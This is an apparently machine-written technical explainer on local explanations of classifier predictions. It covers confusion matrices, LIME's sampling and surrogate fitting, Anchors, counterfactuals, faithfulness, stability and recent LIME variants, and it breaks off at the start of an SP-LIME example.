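# Local explanations of classifier predictions: LIME, related methods and class-level evaluation

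## What class scores show and what a local explanation adds

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a program that names the object in a photograph may have a thousand. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. They then test it on labelled examples that they held back from training. A high score means that the model is mostly right on data of that kind, but it doesn't show what in the input produced the answers. The model may be relying on something that will be missing once people start to use it. Local explanation methods, of which LIME and SHAP are among the best known, estimate which parts of the input produced a single prediction from a finished classifier.

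Most classifiers output a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. A classifier that sorts messages into two topics might return 0.83 for "space" and 0.17 for "medicine", and the reported class is the one with the higher probability. Many explanation methods work on the probability because it can change even when the label doesn't. With more than two classes, there is a probability to explain for each, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, treats each class separately.

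### Three levels of evaluation

Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019), in *ConfusionFlow*, group methods for evaluating a classifier into three levels of detail. At the global level, a single number summarizes performance on the whole dataset, usually accuracy, the share of correct predictions. At the class level, each class has its own scores. At the instance level, an analyst examines individual inputs, with their true labels and the model's outputs, to find the problematic ones.

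The standard class-level tool is the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often inputs of each true class ended up in each predicted class. In the layout that Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022), in *NEO*, describe as typical, rows are true classes and columns are predicted ones. Take an invented test set of 1,000 messages, 500 about medicine and 500 about space, where the classifier gets 470 right in each class:

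| | Predicted medicine | Predicted space |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly medicine** | 470 | 30 |
| **Truly space** | 30 | 470 |

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total, (470 + 470) / 1,000 = 94%. Precision for "space" is the share of messages in the "space" column that are about space, 470 / (470 + 30) = 94%. Recall for "space" is the share of true space messages that the classifier found, 470 / 500 = 94%. The table is symmetric, so the figures for medicine are the same.

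Class scores matter more when the errors fall mostly on one class. A second classifier that gets all 500 medicine messages and 440 of the 500 space messages right also has an accuracy of 94%, but its recall for space is 88%, and its precision for medicine is 500 / 560, or about 89%. The lower recall matters to anyone who needs to catch every space message. Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple, of whom 14 named model evaluation as their main reason for using confusion matrices and seven used them to look for patterns in the errors. They also note that as a model improves, the values on the diagonal grow, sometimes to orders of magnitude more than the other cells, which makes the remaining confusions harder to see.

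None of these figures depends on which words the model used, because each cell of the matrix only counts messages by their true and predicted labels. Suppose that most of the space messages came from one mailing list, whose software adds the word "digest" to the header. One classifier responds to words like "orbit" and "launch". Another labels a message as space if it contains "digest" and as medicine otherwise. If "digest" happens to be missing from 30 space messages and present in 30 medicine messages, the second classifier produces exactly the matrix above. The matrix therefore cannot distinguish the two classifiers, but on a balanced set of messages from another source, without "digest", the second would label everything as medicine and score 50%.

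"Digest" is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Holding back test data does not protect against this when the test data come from the same collection. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case from earlier work on data leakage in which a patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class in both the training and validation data.

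### What "local", "post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" mean

A correctly classified space message may contain both "orbit" and "digest", and reading it alongside its label does not show which word influenced the prediction. A local explanation adds this information, but it covers only one prediction or the model's behaviour close to one input. A feature that matters a great deal across the dataset may be irrelevant to this message, and vice versa.

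These methods are post-hoc, meaning the analyst applies them after training without changing the model. Many are also model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same program can explain a decision tree or a neural network. Some post-hoc methods are not model-agnostic because they use a neural network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input.

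A model-agnostic method uses perturbation, which means running altered copies of the input through the classifier and observing how the output changes. Deleting "digest" from the message sharply lowers the second classifier's probability for "space", while deleting "orbit" has no effect. The main difficulties are choosing which copies to make and summarizing the results in a form a person can read.

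### Which features counted

Attribution is the most common form of the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from individual features, usually as a list of numbers. They distinguish it from explanation, which also covers examples, rules and counterfactuals, and from interpretability, which they use to mean how far a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure.

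A feature's contribution is measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a message a probability of 0.95 for "space" and gives the baseline 0.50. An attribution might then assign +0.43 to "digest", +0.04 to "orbit" and −0.02 to "patient". These add up to 0.45, the whole difference between prediction and baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness, and only some methods guarantee it. Changing the baseline from an empty message to an average medicine message can change the numbers even though the model stays the same. Methods also differ in how they divide the credit among features. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution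 method makes assumptions, and that a list of contributions means little unless the analyst reports those assumptions with it.

A reader given only a list of weights also can't tell which other inputs the weights apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a sentiment classifier that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. An attribution for that sentence correctly gives "not" a positive weight, but a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will make the wrong prediction.

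### Which conditions suffice

An anchor is a rule that, when met, almost always keeps the prediction the same, however the rest of the input changes. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", because the classifier almost always predicts "positive" when both occur.

To make this exact, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the input, and $A$ a set of conditions that $x$ meets. Let $D$ be a distribution of perturbations of $x$; in the film example, $D$ replaces words by others of the same part of speech. $D(z \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to perturbations $z$ that still meet the conditions. Then $A$ is an anchor if

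$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big] \;\geq\; \tau .$$

The left-hand side is the anchor's precision, which is the share of such perturbations that get the same label as the original. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.95 in the 2018 experiments. An anchor's coverage is the probability that a perturbation drawn from $D$ meets its conditions. A rule that includes the entire input is always a valid anchor but a useless one, so the method looks for the anchor with the largest coverage. It starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the most precise candidates at every step. When two candidates are hard to tell apart, it queries the classifier more. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words together anchor a positive restaurant review with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

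"Precision" has two easily confused meanings here. Class precision compares the model's labels with the true labels, while anchor precision compares the model's label on the original input with its labels on altered copies. Because anchor precision doesn't use the true labels, a model that misclassifies every film review could still have anchors with a precision of 1.

Anchors can expose odd behaviour concisely. For one photograph of a dog, the 2018 paper found that the single word "What" was enough to make a question-answering system answer "dog", even when the question was about the floor. It is less clear than the paper's summary suggests that anchors help people more than attributions do. In a study, 26 students of machine learning saw explanations of an income classifier and then predicted its behaviour on new cases, or could say "I don't know". After one anchor, 100% of the predictions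 they made were right, against 68.3% after one LIME explanation, but they made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, against 89.2%. On a second dataset, about reoffending, predictions were about equally accurate after one explanation of either kind (97.8% and 98.1%), and participants with anchors again answered less often. The benefit of anchors seems to be mostly that they help people recognise when they can't predict the classifier's behaviour.

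Anchors do badly near a decision boundary, where the classifier is close to changing its answer. The income model gave one man a probability of only 0.57 of earning above $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country. This anchor shows little more than that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

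### What would change the answer

Someone refused a bank loan may care more about what would have reversed the decision than about what determined it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to some feature values that would have changed the model's result, with all other features kept the same. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got one with an income of £45,000.

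Finding such a case is an optimisation problem. Given the input $x$ and the output $y'$ that the person would like to see, the method searches for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term pulls the model's output towards the target value $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ near $x$. In practice, the method raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

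The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes that would bring a given student to the average prediction. One student, slightly above average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4; for another student it was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they kept the same network but divided each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the features themselves, which are rarely on comparable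 scales, so somebody has to choose how many exam points equal one grade point.

Attributions, anchors and counterfactuals answer different questions about a model, so their results can differ and still all be accurate. Suppose a classifier returns "space" whenever a message contains "orbit" or "shuttle", and a message contains both. Shapley values measured against an empty message give each word half the credit. Either word alone is an anchor, but a counterfactual has to remove both. Deleting only one word doesn't change the prediction, so an analyst who tests words one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

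### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For the classifier that responds only to "digest", an explanation that highlights "orbit" is plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights "digest" is more useful because it is faithful, even though it looks like a malfunction. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since a clumsy one would put the judge on guard.

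They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility, and that better decisions by users prove little about whether the explanation reflects how the model works. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though the explanations have nothing to do with how the model works. Newer experiments support this argument. In tests with planted shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training that made explanations more plausible did not necessarily make models rely less on the shortcut, and that models that behaved better did not necessarily get more plausible explanations.

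A model's "reasoning process" is hard to pin down when an analyst can only query the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness more practically as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input. But they also prove that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

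### What a local explanation leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether the prediction is correct, which can only be checked against the true label. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy for this reason. Each of the 60 errors in the matrix above has a true account of how it came about. A reader who knows the subject may see from such an account that the grounds for a prediction are bad, but the prediction can still be right, just as a prediction made on sensible grounds can be wrong.

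Measuring an error rate takes a labelled test set and a count of the errors, and one explanation or a handful can't replace that. This is why Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME in 2016 as a complement to held-out accuracy and warned that a single explanation is not enough to judge a model. A few explanations also can't establish whether a model is systematically biased. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is good evidence that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues caution against taking that as evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, since a counterfactual shows only some of the factors behind a decision. To find systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistics rather than explanations of individual decisions.

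A local explanation also doesn't show what causes the outcome in the world. "Digest" raises the classifier's probability for "space", but adding the word to a message about kidney stones will not change its subject. The two are easier to confuse with loans. The £45,000 counterfactual holds every other feature fixed, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets the number of months with the current employer, and if the model uses that number, the applicant may be refused again. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which are true of the model because they rest on its actual predictions, from causal recourse, which looks for the easiest set of real actions that would bring the better result. Recourse requires a model of how features such as income and employment affect one another, which cannot be obtained by querying the classifier.

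## The newsgroup classifier: how LIME explains one prediction

The "digest" classifier is invented, but Ribeiro and colleagues described a real one much like it in 2016. They trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with a boundary, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from internet discussion groups, and the model used only individual words as features. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly.

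In LIME's explanation of one prediction, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so a model can label them almost perfectly from that word alone. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then uses the names of frequent posters. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell far below 94%.

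### From a post to a short list of weights

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produced that word list without access to the internals of the support vector machine. It starts by describing the input in terms a person can follow, which need not be the features the classifier uses. For a post, this interpretable representation is a row of ones and zeros with one place for each distinct word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. The original post is a row of ones. The same representation works for a classifier that converts words into lists of numbers with no readable meaning. For a photograph, a separate program cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and a 0 stands for a patch that LIME has greyed out.

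LIME then makes altered copies of the text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the published code does this. For each copy, the code picks at random how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. It removes every occurrence of each chosen word. By default, it makes 5,000 copies. LIME runs each copy through the classifier and records the probability of the class it is explaining.

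Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of a copy $z$ of the input $x$ is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance between the two rows of ones and zeros, which depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. In the published code, which puts an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, a copy without a tenth of its words has a weight of about 0.98 at the default width of 0.25. The weight is about 0.5 for a copy without half of them and 0.02 for one without nine tenths.

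The last step fits a simple model to these weighted results. In general form, LIME's explanation of $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question, $z$ is a copy as the classifier receives it, and $z'$ is the same copy as a row of ones and zeros. The surrogate $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, here linear ones, which add up one number for each word present. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs, weighting nearby copies most heavily, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the 2016 version, $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate that uses at most $K$ words and infinite for any other.

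Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates the choice. It first runs Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and keeps the $K$ words that Lasso selects. It then fits an ordinary weighted regression to those words alone, and the coefficients of this second fit are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the word raised the probability near this input, and a negative one means that the word lowered it.

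The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the speed of the classifier and the number of copies, not on the size of the dataset. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes. For one picture, Inception's top three classes were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

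### Three words and eight copies

A small invented example makes the fit easy to follow. Suppose that only three words in a post affect the prediction: "Posting" ($P$), "Host" ($H$) and "God" ($G$), each of which is 1 if present and 0 if missing. Let the classifier's probability of "Atheism" be

$$f = 0.2 + 0.5P + 0.1H + 0.1PH - 0.1G .$$

The product $PH$ is an interaction, an extra 0.1 that appears only when "Posting" and "Host" occur together. Three words allow eight different copies:

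| "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | Probability of "Atheism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 0.8 |
| present | present | missing | 0.9 |
| present | missing | present | 0.6 |
| present | missing | missing | 0.7 |
| missing | present | present | 0.2 |
| missing | present | missing | 0.3 |
| missing | missing | present | 0.1 |
| missing | missing | missing | 0.2 |

Suppose first that all eight copies have equal weight. Each word's coefficient in the best linear fit is then the average over the four copies that contain it minus the average over the four that don't. For "Posting" this is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. For "Host" it is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and for "God" it is 0.425 − 0.525 = −0.10.

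If the kernel is so narrow that only the original and the three copies missing one word have any influence, each word's coefficient is the drop in probability when that word is removed. Removing "Posting" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, so its coefficient is 0.60. Removing "Host" instead lowers it to 0.6, which gives 0.20, and removing "God" raises it to 0.9, which gives −0.10.

The coefficient of "Host" has risen by a third, although the classifier and the post are the same, because "Host" interacts with "Posting". "Host" adds 0.2 to the probability when "Posting" is present and 0.1 when it isn't, but a linear surrogate can give it only one coefficient. With the wide neighbourhood, that coefficient is an average of the two effects. With the narrow one, it reflects only the effect in the actual post, which contains "Posting". "God" doesn't interact with another word, so its coefficient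 stays the same.

Widths in between give intermediate coefficients. If a copy with $k$ missing words has the weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, the coefficient of "Posting" is $0.5 + 0.1p$ and that of "Host" is $0.1 + 0.1p$, where $p = 1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. At $\sigma = 1$, the coefficients are about 0.573 and 0.173.

Each of these numbers is correct for the neighbourhood that produced it, so a LIME weight is incomplete without its kernel width. The quality of the fit doesn't determine which surrogate to use. The equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.025 on each of the eight copies, while the narrow one is exact on six and off by 0.1 on the two that contain neither "Posting" nor "Host". The narrow surrogate is better for estimating the effect of deleting one word from this post, and the equal-weight one is better for heavily cut versions of it.

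The coefficients also don't add up to the prediction. In the equal-weight fit they sum to 0.60, and the constant term adds 0.175, for a total of 0.775, which is short of the predicted 0.8. LIME therefore lacks the completeness property that some other attribution methods have. This confuses people in practice. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) used LIME on models that predict whether it will rain the next day in Australia. In one case, afternoon humidity had a weight of 0.31 towards rain, although the model's total probability of rain was only 0.21. None of the six people they interviewed could easily make sense of the weights, because the numbers did not seem to add up.

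### What switching parts on and off cannot express

LIME can only measure the effects of changes that its interpretable representation allows. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out any one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no list of patches explains the prediction, however many altered copies LIME makes. LIME will still return patches and weights, but they won't show that the prediction depends on colour tone.

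LIME has a similar limitation with text because it deletes words but never moves them. If a classifier reacts to the order of two words, the weights can show at most that both words matter. An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on word order or colour tone has to choose a different representation or test the idea directly, for instance by converting the sepia photograph to ordinary colours.

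The explanation also depends on what replaces a missing part. A greyed-out patch is a baseline in the sense of the previous section, and other versions of LIME use black, a blurred patch or the patch's average colour. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) point out in *GLIME* that important black regions may get no weight with a black baseline, because replacing them with black changes nothing.

Another limit is that the surrogate is linear. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no set of weights that describes its output well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier's output on the copies and showing users the result along with the weights.

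### What theory says about the weights

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first proof, for tables of numbers, that LIME produces sensible answers on simple models. With such data, unlike with text, LIME divides each feature's training values into bins, by default four with equal numbers of cases. A 1 in the interpretable representation means that the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original's. A weight for "income" is therefore a weight for income being in the original's range.

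They took a linear model, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, and worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows:

$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)} .$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of copies whose value for feature $j$ falls in the same bin as the original's, and $\theta_j$ depends on where that bin lies relative to the centre of the weighted copies. LIME's coefficient is the true slope $a_j$ multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value inside the bin and its average outside.

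LIME gives a feature the model ignores a coefficient of zero, because the model's slope for that feature is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with ten features and the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$. Over 20 runs of 10,000 copies each, the coefficients of the eight unused features stayed near zero apart from sampling noise.

LIME gave the two features that did matter coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. The difference comes entirely from where the input's values lie within the data. Ranking features by LIME's coefficients can therefore give the wrong order of importance even for a linear model, and Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the exact values.

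A feature can even disappear from the explanation. If the weighted copies centre on the middle of the bin, the values above and below it balance out, so the average outside equals the average inside and the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. The centre of the weighted copies shifts with the kernel width, so for some inputs a certain width hides an important feature. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53 in their example, the second feature vanished from the explanation while the first kept its weight. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction at the input itself generally differs from the model's, and that adding more copies doesn't remove the difference.

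This proof leaves out the penalty on large coefficients in LIME's code and uses a slightly different distance. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the default implementation. It confirms that LIME ignores features that a linear model does not use. It also finds potentially misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the input space into regions with a constant output in each. This matters in practice because people often use tree-based models on tabular data.

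The results for text are more favourable. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the coefficients that holds for any model with bounded output. When the kernel is very wide, it reduces, up to a constant factor and small errors, to

$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid w_j \text{ present}\big] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid w_k \text{ present}\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the document. A word gets a high weight if the model's average output over copies that contain it is well above the typical average for the other words. The formula also implies that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, which helps with random forests, whose output is an average over trees.

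They tested the theory on a model that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words clearly positive weights, with the largest for "food", and gave the others weights near zero. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a word is roughly 1.36 times the word's coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. So if a simple text model relies on "Posting", LIME should identify that word. However, the newsgroup classifier's boundary is not linear, so neither of these cases applies to it directly.

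Explanations of text predictions can also change with the kernel width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A reader using the default width of 0.25 would conclude that "came" supports the prediction, but would conclude the opposite with a somewhat narrower kernel. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

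For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, the coefficient LIME gives a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that follows the model's gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. This connects LIME, which only queries the model, with a method that needs access to the model's internals.

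### Why two runs can disagree

All these formulas describe what LIME would return with an unlimited number of copies. An actual run uses a random sample of them, so a second run on the same input can give different weights. Dieber and Kirrane had to fix the random seed, the number that determines which copies the program draws, to get repeatable output. Fixing the seed only hides the variation. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, repeats each explanation ten times with different seeds and measures how much the coefficients vary.

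Tan and colleagues found that LIME's proximity weights can make explanations of image predictions less robust to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to it. Tan and colleagues explained predictions for 100 images with ten seeds each and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches across runs. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With LIME's default width of 0.25 for images and more than 2,000 copies, the index was only about 0.4. Dropping the proximity weights made the explanations more stable.

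Their explanation is that almost all the copies have almost no weight. They measure distance by counting missing patches, so at a width of 0.25, a copy missing one patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. A copy missing 10 of 20 patches has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME's image sampler keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so nearly every copy lacks around half of them. The chance that a copy lacks at most one of 20 patches is about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 2,000 usually contains no such copy.

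The penalty in LIME's code makes this worse. The code fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which minimises the error plus the sum of the squared coefficients times a constant (1 by default). When the copies have tiny weights, shrinking the coefficients reduces this total more than fitting the data does.

In the three-word example, about 625 of 5,000 copies drawn evenly from the eight possibilities lack only "Posting". At a width of 0.25, their combined weight under this distance is about 0.00007. With a penalty of strength 1 on the three coefficients, the coefficient of "Posting" is about 0.00004 instead of 0.60. The ranking of features then depends on tiny differences between coefficients that are all close to zero.

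The same width has a much milder effect under the cosine distance that LIME uses for text, where a half-deleted document keeps a weight of about 0.5. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore treat the penalty as negligible for documents with a few dozen distinct words and 5,000 copies. Tan and colleagues' diagnosis thus depends on how the program measures distance, and it may not account for every unstable explanation. There is no strong guarantee of stability for text either. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound on the number of copies needed for a stable answer grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor $e^{10/\sigma^2}$, about $10^{69}$ at the default width. LIME did far better than the bound in their 100-run tests, so the bound is very loose, but it doesn't guarantee a stable answer from a single run of 5,000 copies.

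Tan and colleagues proposed drawing the copies directly from the weighted distribution, so that every copy counts equally. One version of their method, GLIME, keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and approaches LIME's answer with far fewer copies. They report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies at the default width.

That result needs some care because, at a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999. Practically every copy is therefore the original picture, and a method that learns nothing can also be perfectly repeatable. The results at larger widths are better evidence. Another version adds random noise around the original input instead of replacing parts with a baseline, so it avoids near-identical copies and needs no baseline.

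### New samplers and new surrogates

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants of LIME. Nine of them keep a linear surrogate and mostly change how LIME draws or weights the copies. One of these, OptiLIME, searches for a kernel width that balances a good fit against stability. Recent work also changes the surrogate.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, change both the sampling and the surrogate for tabular data. Their method, HF-LIME, makes each copy by picking a random direction from the input and then a distance along it. It chooses the distances so that the copies thin out away from the input, following the kernel, and therefore need no weights. It then fits a spline, a surrogate made of straight pieces whose slope can change at chosen values. They compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier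 method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, on five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. They measured the typical gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's over 50,000 fresh points near each input.

HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average, and LEMON's was 47% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from the sampling, and the spline reduced the remaining error by about a third. For a random forest on diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the error fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.036 with LEMON and 0.009 with HF-LIME. But LEMON did better for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default tabular width, where the error was 0.985 with LIME, 0.228 with LEMON and 0.287 with HF-LIME. That default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that it is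 too wide to count as local.

A nonlinear surrogate is harder to summarise than a linear one. HF-LIME sums the contributions of all the pieces that involve a feature and reports one number. That number doesn't show where the model's behaviour changes, which is the information that made the surrogate more accurate.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a decision tree instead. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary tree to the copies, converts it into a small neural network that replaces the yes-or-no splits with gradual transitions, and adjusts that network to match the classifier more closely. They measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average. On the five classification datasets among their eight, the mean $R^2$ was about 0.40 for a linear surrogate, 0.57 for the ordinary tree and 0.67 for NDT-LIME. On house prices in Ames, Iowa,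 the linear surrogate was better, at 0.865 against 0.713.

The extra flexibility reduced stability on some datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that would require some way to recognise the best explanation among several runs. A person who runs the method only once gets a less repeatable explanation.

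*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) moves the sampling to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. If an input lies far from the boundary, nearly all of LIME's nearby copies may have the same label, so they contain little information about what would change it. ABLE creates 150 neighbours by adding a small amount of noise to the input. For each neighbour, it searches for the smallest change that flips the label and then for a small change that flips it back. This gives pairs of points close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to all the pairs as the surrogate.

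On six tabular datasets with three neural networks each, ABLE's best version had a mean $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. GLIME's advantage on images did not carry over to these tables, possibly because LIME's tabular kernel is already wide and doesn't produce vanishing weights. ABLE improved stability less. When Khadka and colleagues added slight noise to the input and compared the top five features, the average overlap was 0.915 for the same version of ABLE, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME.

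The gain in fit is probably smaller than it looks. Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small, so its surrogate may have had an easier region to approximate. LIME also scored clearly higher in one of the 18 comparisons, with 0.946 against 0.874 for the best ABLE version on income data. The ABLE version with the highest average needs the network's gradients and took 1.4 to 3.8 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2. A model-agnostic version of ABLE reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.831.

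ABLE also differs somewhat from LIME in what its weights describe. For a post that the newsgroup classifier labels as atheist with near certainty, LIME's weights describe how deleting words from that post changes the probability. The weights of ABLE's surrogate indicate which features decide the label at the nearest part of the boundary, which may be far from the post itself.

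## Choosing a few explanations to judge a whole model

LIME's explanation of one newsgroup post showed that the classifier relied on header words for that post, but not how often it did so on others. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier has to judge all of its predictions, but doesn't have time to read an explanation for every post. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to read the budget, $B$. The problem is choosing which $B$ inputs to show.

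Picking inputs at random is simplest, but many of them will repeat each other. Another option is to read the classifier's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. That isn't very surprising, because relying on a word like "Posting" mostly gives correct answers on posts from the same collection.

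### How SP-LIME picks documents

SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick") starts from a LIME explanation of every document in a collection. It arranges the weights in a matrix $W$ with one row per document and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of document $i$, ignoring its sign, and is 0 if the word isn't in that explanation. Each word then gets a global importance,

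$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}\,,$$

which is high for words that have large weights or appear in many explanations. The coverage of a set $V$ of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\; I_j .$$

Each word counts only once, so a document adds nothing if its explanation contains only words the reader has already seen. SP-LIME looks for the $B$ documents that together have the highest coverage.

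Here is an invented matrix for five posts and five words:

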